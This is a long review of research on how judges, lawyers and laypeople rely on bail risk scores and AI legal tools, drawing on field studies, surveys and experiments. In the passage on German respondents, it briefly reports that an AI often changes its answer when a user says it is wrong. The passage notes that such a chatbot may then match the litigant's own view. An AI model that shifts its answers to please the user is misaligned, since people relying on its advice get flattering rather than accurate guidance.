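| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
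| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation made the decision it recommended in about three-quarters of cases, but that rate overstates their reliance on it. Judges who had not seen the recommendation made the same decision in 70% of cases, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The PSA did influence judges, who imposed cash bail more often on defendants it rated as risky and less often on the others. These changes largely offset each other, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly moved.

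Even this effect may overstate what happens in ordinary use. Dane County judges saw the score in only about half their cases, and in Noti and Chen's lab experiment people relied more on advice that appeared only some of the time. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how an experiment's design can change the measured effect on decisions. Its simulated judges either keep the original decision or adopt the recommendation, so the simulation can't show how real judges would respond to a different design.

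Seeing the PSA did not make the judges' decisions significantly more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as an error if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was arrested, or imposed cash bail on someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but random assignment lets researchers measure the change in it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 defendants would cause no trouble on a signature bond, whether or not the judge sees the score. If judges without the score give signature bonds to 65 of those 80, they impose needless bail on 15. If judges with the score give signature bonds to 68, they impose needless bail on 12. Researchers can see the 65 and the 68, so they can calculate that needless bail fell by three without knowing that the total is 80.

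Following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have led to more needless bail than the judges imposed. This comparison is a poor test of the PSA's predictions because the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judges imposed it in 25%. If most defendants would have behaved well, a harsher rule will produce more needless bail even if it ranks them by risk as well as a judge does. The researchers also had a language model, Llama 3, make the decisions from the same facts, and it was also harsher than the judges.

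A Dane County judge could have thought the PSA's predictions were good and still overridden many of its recommendations because she thought the cutoff for cash bail was too low.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates disagreement about where to set the risk cutoff from disagreement about which defendants are risky. The working paper covers 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation to release or detain, and other facts, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charges. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

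The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how many of the 80 with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested. Because the release rates were equal, a judge would do worse than the algorithm by choosing the wrong people to release, not by preferring a stricter or more lenient cutoff.

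Some of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Judges worked in rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place came before a particular judge more or less by chance. The researchers took all defendants below a given score and plotted each judge's release rate against the failure rate among those released. They extended the trend line to the point where a judge would release everyone. Many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so they did not have to extend the line far.

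By this estimate, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 percentage points). On average, their choices raised the failure rate among released defendants by 2.4 points, or about 15%. The result was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests.

The paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random. This finding is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. It rests on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have failed if released, compared with 15.9% of those whom judges released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more failures in total, despite the lower rate.

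The Dane County judges look better than these judges partly because the two studies used different tests. The courts also differed. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from the report before the hearing. Hearings lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended. The judges had little chance to learn anything that could justify an override, so the 90% figure may not apply to courts where judges hear from both sides.

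### What set the better judges apart

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. Estimates for individual judges were imprecise, so Angelova and colleagues compared a group that probably did worse than the algorithm with a group that had a better chance of beating it.

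The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges, at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts behind the score. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict performance. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that was the only significant result among eight characteristics, so it could be due to chance.

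The main difference seemed to be how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict risk. They also set money bail more often. The better judges relied more on conditions such as drug treatment and supervision. When 28 of the judges answered a survey about what mattered to them in setting money bail, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. The survey did not cover how accurate they thought the scores were.

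Judges also reacted to other cases that had little to do with the one in front of them. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, judges' release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then recovered. The rate fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. Failure rates among the people released did not detectably improve. The weaker judges seemed to account for the reaction, though the difference between them and the stronger judges was not quite statistically significant.

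### Overrides in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, with release without money bail as the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but the median judge overruled that default about two thirds of the time. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* calculates that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. The release rate was much higher than the frequency of overrides suggests because many defendants evidently got out by paying bail.

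The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the small improvement had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores. It also describes 2019 research that found judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, an economist who has studied risk assessment in both states, explained that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones.

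Other courts have had similar trouble. According to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. Judges can also differ widely in how often they follow recommendations. In RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

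In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts adopted one risk-scoring tool for sentencing to identify low-risk nonviolent offenders for diversion from jail or prison, and another that allowed longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that courts diverted fewer than half of the people the first tool recommended for diversion.

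The recommendations nevertheless had an effect. Offenders whose scores fell just inside the cutoff for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. People just either side of the cutoff are almost equally risky, so the recommendation probably caused the difference. Across all nonviolent offenders, incarceration stayed about the same because low scorers were locked up less and high scorers more. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

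### Why judges override

The decline in Virginia could mean that judges stopped believing in the scores, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges did not find them useful. An accurate score can still be useless if it only repeats what a judge already knows, such as that a man with ten convictions is likely to reoffend. The researchers could not establish how much the scores added to what judges already knew. They did find that reoffending was hard to predict. Even their own model explained less than 3% of the variation, though it could still sort many defendants by risk. Judges would have had some reason to doubt the tool's accuracy, but the study did not measure whether they did.

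A low opinion of a tool's overall accuracy also does not explain why Kentucky judges read the same score differently for Black and white defendants, or why judges override scores more often in one direction than the other.

Private information, meaning facts that the judge knows and the tool does not use, better explains some overrides. If such information were usually valuable, overrides would tend to improve outcomes, but in the mid-Atlantic city they did so for only about one judge in ten. In Dane County, seeing the PSA did not make judges noticeably better at identifying its mistakes. These results cast doubt on the quality of the information, or on how judges used it, but they do not show that judges had another motive. For example, a judge who jails a man because he has no telephone may sincerely believe that she has noticed something the algorithm does not account for.

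Judges describe a fear of blame, and many told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has larger consequences for them than jailing someone who would not have. The results for sex offenders in Virginia fit this account. The tool could only authorise longer sentences, yet average sentences fell after it was introduced. A low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient. Judges may instead have learned that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but the tool only ranked offenders and gave no reoffending rates. Albright found that lenient recommendations made Kentucky judges more lenient in marginal cases, which also fits. The fall in releases after a violent arrest fits too, although Angelova and colleagues attribute it to the vividness of recent events.

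Fear of blame can't fully explain the overrides in the mid-Atlantic city or Dane County, where judges seem to have found the tools too harsh. The earlier calculation about blame implies that if fear of it were the main cause, judges would override mostly toward jail, as Kentucky's judges did. But in the mid-Atlantic city, judges rejected over half of the recommendations to detain and only an eighth of those to release. In Dane County, judges who saw the PSA rejected 48% of its recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for signature bonds.

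Judges' aims other than prediction mattered most in Virginia, where the scores were used in sentencing. Young offenders had high risk scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Use of the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) call the judges' departures from the recommendations "suggestive of alternative objectives". A judge who spares a 19-year-old may believe the score is accurate but think that risk should not decide the sentence.

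Stevenson and Doleac expect reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions too, which would mean that earlier research overstated judges' prediction errors. The evidence from the mid-Atlantic city goes against this. The law there allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm within every group that the researchers examined. Some of these groups contained defendants of similar age, so leniency towards the young can't explain the judges' poor choices within them.

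Some judges may also care whether a decision looks legitimate. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) notes that scores are supposed to make pretrial decisions more legitimate by following an objective procedure, but some scholars argue that scores make these decisions less legitimate by reinforcing existing inequalities. A judge who agreed with either position could follow or reject a score for that reason, without a firm view of its accuracy.

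### Why experience does not correct beliefs about accuracy

A judge who is wrong about a tool's accuracy will have trouble finding out from her own cases, because she learns nothing about how the people she jails would have behaved. The figures from the mid-Atlantic city show how little feedback remains. The failure rates below are implied by the paper's averages:

| Recommendation | Decision | Share of cases | Failed after release |
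|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 74% | About 14% |
| Release | Detain | 10% | Nobody can know |
| Detain | Release | 9% | About 29% |
| Detain | Detain | 7% | Nobody can know |

The second row contains some 3,800 defendants whom judges detained against the algorithm's recommendation, or about 60 for the average judge. If most of them would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, a judge would not learn this from experience. She might go on believing that she had prevented 60 failures the algorithm would have missed.

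The third row is misleading in another way. Defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain failed about twice as often as those whom the algorithm recommended releasing, so its recommendations did help predict failure. But about seven in ten of the defendants it recommended detaining did not fail after judges released them. A judge who checked these cases one at a time would find that she had usually been right to overrule the algorithm, and could conclude that it was a bad tool.

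To tell whether the algorithm's warnings are informative, a judge would need to compare failure rates, but one judge sees few relevant cases. The average judge in the study handled about 610 cases in nearly three and a half years. In about 53 of these, the judge would have released a defendant the algorithm recommended detaining, and about 15 of those defendants would have failed. If they had been no riskier than the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, seven or eight would have failed. The judge's evidence is therefore seven or eight extra failures in over three years, scattered among hundreds of other cases. The judge may not hear about these failures, since a defendant who is arrested again usually comes before a different judge.

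The failures judges hear about are likely to be the worst ones, because the news covers a killing by a released defendant but not the many court appearances that pass without incident. A judge who learns mainly from such killings will overestimate the danger of release and may blame the risk score for them, even if defendants with that score fail exactly as often as the tool predicts.

Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who failed. This would help judges learn which facts matter, but it would give them a one-sided picture unless it also covered the released defendants who caused no trouble. Laboratory experiments also suggest that people learn from feedback how common failure is more readily than they learn who will fail. To learn how the defendants she jails would have behaved if released, a judge would need results from more lenient colleagues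 who release similar defendants. Courts that assign cases more or less at random already have the records to make that comparison.

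## What judges and lawyers say in surveys and interviews

Since 2024, researchers have surveyed and interviewed judges, lawyers and law students, mostly about language models or AI in general rather than risk scores. The answers call for some caution, because Kennedy and colleagues found legal professionals whose comments about an algorithm did not match how closely they followed it.

### What federal judges use

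*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges by email in December 2025, and 112 replied. About 62% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22% did so daily or weekly. Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30%. Two judges said they used AI to make decisions, and five said they used it to inform decisions.

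The survey had no multiple-choice question about accuracy or trust. The closest question was about AI's potential for the judiciary, and nearly equal numbers of judges were optimistic and worried. The judges' choice of tools is less direct evidence. About 38% had used the AI research features of Westlaw, a legal database, compared with 29% who had used ChatGPT for work. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that judges may prefer tools from familiar vendors that they perceive as reliable.

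Availability could also explain the preference. Chambers already use Westlaw for ordinary research, and some judges complained that their courts had approved hardly any AI tools. One judge trusted the AI in Westlaw and its competitor Lexis to find real cases, but did not yet have permission to use it.

Jaitley and colleagues point out that a legal database can reduce the risk of invented cases more easily than the risk of misstating what a real case decided. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* cites a 2024 Stanford study in which the two companies' tools made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. The companies say the tools have improved significantly since then.

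Even reported use depended on how the survey asked about it. When asked what they used AI for, 56 judges said they did not use it in their work, but 15 of them had just reported using one of the listed tools, including three who did so weekly. Some may have thought they used AI too little to count, or may not have considered a Westlaw feature to be AI.

### The judges who did not answer

Random sampling stopped the researchers from picking enthusiasts, but it could not make the chosen judges reply. The last column here follows from the survey's percentages:

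| Court | Judges asked | Replied | Had used AI in their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 92 | 31 (34%) | 20 |
| Magistrate | 177 | 32 (18%) | 20 |
| District | 182 | 43 (24%) | 23 |
| Appeals | 51 | 6 (12%) | 6 |
| All | 502 | 112 (22%) | 69 |

Response rates differed between courts, but weighting each court by its actual number of judges only changes the overall share of AI users from 62% to 63%. The share could be off by much more if, within each court, judges who had used AI were more likely to reply. All six appeals judges who replied had used AI, which fits that possibility, but six people are too few to establish it.

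Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but this covers only random sampling error. If the 390 judges who did not reply used AI at half the rate of those who did, 38% of the whole sample would be users. The survey could also underestimate AI use because, as the researchers note, some judges may not have replied to avoid revealing that they used it.

### Using a tool without trusting it

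The judges' written comments give more detail about accuracy than their multiple-choice answers do. One judge lets clerks use AI to find starting points for research but tells them that it is "never to be trusted" and that they must verify everything. Another thought AI could be enormously helpful even though it regularly produces fiction. A third had heard of an AI-generated transcript summary that included a witness who never testified, and did not intend to use AI until it stopped making things up.

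All three judges seem to have had a low opinion of AI's accuracy, but only the third treated that as a reason not to use it. They may have disagreed about how easily someone could catch the errors. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge and one of the survey's authors, told Wu that AI instantly produces case chronologies that would take his clerks half an hour to an hour.

Suppose a judge needs 45 minutes to write a chronology by hand, 10 to check an AI's version, and another 20 to correct it if it contains mistakes. The AI saves her 35 minutes when its version has no mistakes and 15 when it does. As long as her checks catch every error, she can sensibly use the tool whatever she thinks of its accuracy. But if checking a legal memo takes as long as writing one, the AI saves time only if she skips some of the checks, so her belief about its accuracy matters a great deal.

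Rodriguez's own habits fit this account. He sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after he has decided the case and only in areas of law he knows well, where he should find mistakes quickly.

Surveys cannot measure whether judges check as carefully as they say they do. Two federal judges had to correct court documents in 2025 after a clerk and an intern used AI. A judge with thousands of pending cases admitted to Jaitley and colleagues that invented cases in lawyers' filings would probably go unnoticed unless the other side pointed them out.

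Some judges also avoid AI because they fear disgrace. One said they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with invented citations. Even a very low error rate might be too high for that judge, much as in the earlier calculation where a judge faced extra blame for errors made by following a system.

Several judges also worried that clerks and young lawyers would lose the ability to research, write and think for themselves. More accurate AI would not remove this worry and could increase it, because people would have less reason to do the work themselves.

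### Tasks that British judges want to keep

*Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports on three one-hour focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. The judges' comments suggest that whether a tool is reliable enough depends on the task and on whether a judge can check the result. One said that judges have to check everything issued in their name because they are personally responsible for it. Another described treating human assistants' work the same way, going back to the cases and documents even after an assistant has analysed the cases or prepared a chronology.

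Judges' views on whether AI suited a task could depend on the court. One judge found it tedious to restate the facts on appeal, where an earlier court has usually settled them, and saw a use for AI there. In a trial court, the judge must work out who is telling the truth, and the judges did not want to delegate that.

The consequences of a decision also mattered. One judge contrasted a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, which a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool might resolve, with sending someone to prison or taking children into care. Another could imagine society deciding that a human must make decisions about removing children, even if AI would make them better.

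Some judges doubted that anyone could show that AI is better at hard cases. When the Supreme Court splits three to two, with different reasoning on each side, there is no agreed answer to test a machine against. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later chapter by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen on the same discussions, adds a judge's objection that AI works by prediction and does not reason its way to a judgment, which would still apply if every prediction were right.

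These views come disproportionately from the most senior judges. Supreme Court judges in the groups wrote their own judgments and took pride in the wording. Solovey and colleagues found more openness to AI drafting for courts with many more cases and less time to write.

### Forensic software

Judges may be less sceptical of software when it is presented as evidence. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in US public defence, which provides lawyers to defendants who cannot afford one. The interviewees, mainly lawyers and the specialists who help them, discussed facial recognition and other software that the government uses to convict people. They said judges and jurors tended to accept such software uncritically, which made it harder to challenge.

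Much of the research concerned programs that interpret DNA mixtures. These programs compare a defendant's genetic profile with a sample from a crime scene and calculate a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the sample would be 1,000 times as probable if the defendant contributed to it as if he did not. An analyst first estimates how many people contributed and chooses the two explanations to compare. A program that does well in general tests could therefore still give a misleading ratio if the analyst made a poor choice.

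Judges can't look up the correct likelihood ratio the way they can look up a case that a chatbot cites. Defenders need expert help to find flaws, and many lack the money or time for it. Jin and Salehi cite a national study in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload.

Several defenders also said that prosecutors and software companies had withdrawn the evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine the software closely. If this is common, judges will mostly see software that nobody has examined thoroughly. They could then think it is accurate because they seldom hear about its failures in court.

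The interviews are second-hand evidence of what judges and jurors believe. Defenders oppose AI evidence as part of their job, so one who lost a case might see a juror as uncritical even if the juror had thought carefully before accepting it. Still, the defenders describe judges and jurors trusting AI too readily, whereas many judges in the federal survey were wary of it and insisted on checking it.

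### Framing, experience and willingness to adopt

The preprint *Judging AI* reports an experiment on 317 judges recruited through the National Judicial College, which trains American judges. Each judge read one of three randomly assigned messages: one said AI could enhance the judge's role, one said it could improve efficiency, and one was neutral. The judges then rated how useful and easy to use AI was, how much they trusted it in eight legal contexts, and how willing they were to adopt it.

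In one preprint, a message about AI enhancing the judge's role raised judges' ratings of AI's usefulness, their willingness to adopt it and their trust in it. The choice of message explained 6% of the variation in perceived usefulness, 4% in willingness to adopt AI and 2% in trust. These effects are small, but they show that describing AI's purpose differently can change stated trust even when the tools' measured accuracy stays the same. The message may also have made judges think AI was more accurate, but perceived accuracy is not among the measures listed in the preprint.

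Experience with AI was the strongest predictor of the judges' answers. With the model's other factors held constant, a judge whose experience was one standard deviation above average was 0.37 standard deviations more willing to adopt AI, but only 0.10 standard deviations more trusting. Experienced judges may use AI for tasks that don't require much trust, such as those where they can check the output. But a judge who already uses AI is partly reporting a habit when she says she is willing to use it. Willingness may also have led to the experience.

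Jaitley and colleagues found a similar link between judges' use of AI at home and at work. The link had a Cramér's V of 0.36, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Judges may grow comfortable with AI in private life and then bring it to work, or some judges may simply like new technology.

The judges in *Judging AI* trusted AI more for research and education than for sentencing, bail or parole. A single trust rating doesn't show whether they thought AI was less accurate at those decisions or thought a person should make them.

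Judges who thought AI was procedurally fair tended to see it as more legitimate, trust it more and be more willing to use it. The estimated effect of fairness on willingness through legitimacy and trust was 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.10). But the researchers randomised only the messages, not the judges' beliefs about fairness. They assumed the order of the steps in their model, and judges who already wanted to use AI may have been more inclined to call it fair. Fine (2025), in a dissertation also titled *Judging AI*, likewise names trust and procedural justice as key predictors of adoption.

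### Fairness as a rival to accuracy

If trust depends on fairness, a lawyer might distrust a system she believes is accurate. *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kleanthous and Kasinidou, 2025) provides some evidence on this from 150 law students and young lawyers, recruited online and mostly not yet working in law. Participants read about systems used outside the courts: one set car insurance premiums, one chose which passenger to move off an overbooked flight, and one divided a $50,000 loan between two applicants.

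Participants rated six statements about each decision. The one about trust was demanding, because it asked whether they would trust the system's decision more than a human's. The other ratings all rose with it:

| Statement | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| The process was fair | 0.70 |
| The person deserved the outcome | 0.68 |
| The system considered appropriate factors | 0.65 |
| I agree with the decision | 0.60 |
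| I understand the process | 0.39 |

None of the statements participants rated was about accuracy. The closest measure is agreement with the decision, since people who cannot check a system's answers may judge its accuracy by whether it agrees with them. The published correlations imply that trust was more closely related to fairness than to agreement. Among participants who gave the same fairness rating, the correlation between agreement and trust would be only about 0.13, compared with about 0.46 between fairness and trust among participants who agreed with the decision equally.

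Fairness therefore seems to predict trust better than accuracy does in these scenarios, but the scenarios favored that result. In one, the airline moved a 55-year-old man rather than a 35-year-old woman, using a system that considered age and gender. Participants had strong grounds for calling this unfair but no obvious way to judge its accuracy. Perceived accuracy could matter much more for a facial recognition match, which is either right or wrong.

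In the loan scenario, participants saw three versions in which the system considered the same facts but divided the money differently. Their trust differed significantly between the versions, even though they had learned nothing new about how often the system was right. They regarded an equal split as the most just and giving everything to one applicant as the least just.

In the insurance scenario, 35% of participants (53 people) called the process fair, but only 20% would trust the system more than a human. So at least 23 of the people who called the process fair would not trust the system more than a human.

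### What selection and shared questionnaires do to correlations

Suppose a future survey asks judges about both accuracy and trust, and that the correlation among all judges is 0.5. The figure in the survey will depend on who replies. If *r* is the correlation among all judges, and *u* is how widely the respondents' accuracy ratings vary compared with everyone's, the correlation among respondents is

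*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If mainly judges who think well of AI reply, their accuracy ratings might vary only 60% as much as those of all judges, and the correlation would fall to 0.33. If strong supporters and opponents reply but indifferent judges don't, the ratings might vary 1.5 times as much, and the correlation would rise to 0.65. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and that only a judge's accuracy rating affects whether she replies, so real surveys could differ from it in other ways.

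The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on 13 one-hour interviews with state and federal judges, all of whom already used generative AI, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. The interviews can show how early adopters work, but without non-users for comparison, they cannot show whether judges who think AI is accurate are more likely to use it.

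Asking about accuracy and trust in the same questionnaire can also raise the correlation between them considerably. If general enthusiasm for technology accounted for 30% of the variation in each rating, the two ratings would have a correlation of 0.30 even if judges' views of accuracy had no effect on their trust.

The answers of the 150 law students and young lawyers may partly reflect a general tendency to give high or low ratings, since all six of their ratings rose together. The weakest of the fifteen correlations was 0.39, between trust and understanding the process. If that correlation came entirely from this tendency, and the tendency affected every question equally, removing it would lower the correlation between fairness and trust from 0.70 to about 0.51. The true correction is probably smaller, because people may well trust a process more when they understand it.

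A survey could reduce the problem by asking about accuracy and trust on different days, or by asking for a numerical estimate of accuracy, such as how many of 100 citations from a tool would be real. Researchers could also compare the answers with records of what judges did. The Law Gazette reports that Solovey and colleagues propose a randomised experiment comparing judges who have access to AI with judges who don't. It would measure outcomes such as cases completed, reversals on appeal and litigants' satisfaction. To learn whether perceived accuracy affects reliance, the researchers would also have to ask the judges how often they expect the tool to be right, then record when they follow it.

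## How litigants and the public judge AI advice and AI-assisted rulings

A litigant may ask a chatbot for advice, or she may receive a ruling that a judge made with AI's help or that an AI made alone. She can ignore advice she doubts, but she can only accept a ruling or appeal it. Her belief about the system's accuracy may therefore matter differently for advice and rulings. Research on the public has mostly measured other beliefs, such as whether the process is fair.

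### What a belief about accuracy could change

Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's £1,000 deposit, and the tenant will recover it only if she follows correct advice. She believes that a lawyer would be right 90% of the time, a chatbot 70%, and her own reading of the law 50%. The lawyer charges £600 and the chatbot is free. On average, she would end up with £300 by paying the lawyer, £700 by using the chatbot and £500 by relying on herself. She should use the chatbot, even though she thinks the lawyer is much more accurate.

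Paying the lawyer £600 for 20 percentage points of extra accuracy is worthwhile only if the claim exceeds £3,000. If a test result convinced the tenant that the chatbot was right 80% of the time, that threshold would rise to £6,000. The result would change her choice only if her claim were between these two amounts. A tenant who could not afford £600 would compare the chatbot only with her own reading of the law.

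Now suppose she loses in court. Before the ruling, she was 90% sure she was in the right, and she believes the AI system behind the ruling is correct in 95% of cases. If her errors and the system's are independent, the earlier calculation for a judge who disagrees with a system gives only a 68% chance that the ruling is correct. She could reasonably consider an appeal even though she thinks the system is excellent. A litigant who overrates her own case will find an accuracy figure even less persuasive, so she may need another reason to accept the result, such as a sense that someone considered her evidence.

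### Acting on advice from a chatbot or a lawyer

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people in the UK would act on legal advice from a language model. Three lawyers and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, which the researchers based on posts in an online forum. Each participant read nine answers from the model and nine from the lawyers. For each answer, they rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on it.

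| Participants | Language model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 who did not know the source | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 78 who did not know the source (repeat experiment) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| 50 who knew the source | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People who did not know the source were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. Among people who knew the source, the difference was not significant. Naming the source seems to have helped the lawyers more than the model, but there is no sign that the AI label made people less willing to act on the advice. Average willingness was high in every case, considering that each answer was a single paragraph.

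In a third experiment, 110 people guessed who had written each answer and did only slightly better than chance (AUC = 0.59). People in the first two experiments were therefore probably responding mostly to the text itself.

Schneiders and colleagues neither asked participants how accurate they thought the advice was nor checked its accuracy themselves. Some of the answers they print conflict, so the choice between them could matter. One person asked about a coloured metal fence that their council had rejected. The model's answer was to comply with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a specially protected area. Another question mentioned a "Road Traffic Offenses law". The model's answer repeated the name as though the law existed, while the lawyer worked out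 which Act the questioner probably meant.

Laypeople cannot easily see such differences and may judge advice by how it sounds. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complicated language for quality, since the model's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but harder to read. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, partly because clients can sue them for negligence, whereas language models often sound sure. For instance, the lawyer who advised a tenant with a dog called the tenant's best argument "a hard argument to make", which is useful to know but unlikely to make anyone feel confident about acting.

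People's willingness to ask AI for legal advice also depends on the problem. Schneiders and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 45% of laypeople said they would be likely to use a language model for legal advice. The figure was 58% for tenancy law and 25% for civil disputes. Respondents might think models know tenancy law better, or they might be less willing to pay a lawyer for a tenancy problem.

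*Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review by Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), cites research with simulated legal cases which found that ChatGPT often leads laypeople to trust it too much. The *Objection Overruled!* experiments cannot confirm this because they did not check the answers, so it is unclear whether a willingness of 7.2 out of 9 is too high.

### Weighing errors against cost

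When people describe the risks of legal AI in their own words, they mention accuracy most often. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), 488 Germans read a story about a tenant and a landlord who both ask an AI for advice, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. Respondents then listed risks and benefits of each use.

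Respondents named AI errors most often as a risk of both advice and mediation. For advice, gaps in the system's knowledge, such as not knowing the applicable law, came second, and the lack of a human element came third. For mediation, the lack of a human element came second. Respondents seem to have cared about accuracy in both roles, but to have minded the lack of a human more when AI was mediating.

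The main benefit respondents saw in AI legal advice was help with documents and legal options, followed by saving time and money. For mediation, they listed saving time first and saving money second. Better or more neutral decisions were a secondary benefit in both cases. Like the tenant with the £1,000 deposit, many people who favour legal AI may do so because it is cheap and quick, without thinking it is more accurate than a lawyer or judge.

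Some respondents weighed AI's advantages against its disadvantages. One thought professional advice was probably more accurate, but would still use AI to learn the basics. Another thought the advantages were greater because AI helps people who cannot afford a lawyer. A third argued that saving time and money could not make up for AI's failure to consider what is unique to a case.

Respondents also pointed out that the quality of advice depends on the person asking. An AI is given only one side of the dispute, and someone who describes a problem vaguely may get an answer to a different one. One respondent had noticed that AI often changes its answer when a user tells it that it is wrong. A litigant could therefore be right that a chatbot does well in tests and still get bad advice from it. She would be especially unlikely to notice the bad advice if the chatbot had changed its answer to match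 her view.

Respondents rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for mediation. These are surprisingly close, given that a litigant can ignore advice but not a ruling, but respondents gave both ratings in the same survey after reading about a single dispute. "Mediation" could also mean a proposal that either side may refuse, which is closer to advice than to a judgment. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Sela, in which people thought a procedure was fair when software acted as a mediator but not when it acted as an arbitrator, whose decision normally binds both sides.

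Kieslich and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predicted these ratings. People who thought AI recommendations were trustworthy, fair and unbiased were more likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks. Knowledge of AI, use of AI and opinions of the German legal system made no detectable difference. Together, the characteristics explained only about 11% of the variation in ratings. The statistical model did not include perceived accuracy, so the survey shows that people often think of errors but not how much errors affect their overall judgement.

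According to Kieslich and colleagues, the EU's AI Act classes AI mediation as high-risk but not AI advice to citizens. Providers of high-risk systems must disclose accuracy, among other requirements. If Kieslich and colleagues are right, courts will receive accuracy information about systems whose rulings litigants cannot refuse, while a person deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice may get only a general warning that it makes mistakes. However, Schneiders and colleagues think the high-risk rules may also apply to AI that offers legal services.

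### Trust in an algorithmic judge

Yalcin and colleagues asked Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk to imagine that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce. Some read that an experienced local judge would decide the case, and others that a fully automated AI system would. Participants rated how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable the judge was, and the researchers averaged the four ratings into a trust score from 1 to 9. In the first experiment, with 608 people, trust averaged 6.64 for the human judge and 5.71 for the algorithm. In a second experiment, with 1,214 people, the averages were almost the same, at 6.58 and 5.65.

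Participants trusted the algorithm less than the human, but their average rating of it was still above the middle of the scale. Part of the gap may be due to the descriptions, which could have made the human seem more competent. Participants read that the human was "experienced" and that the AI system was new, although it had been in place for some time.

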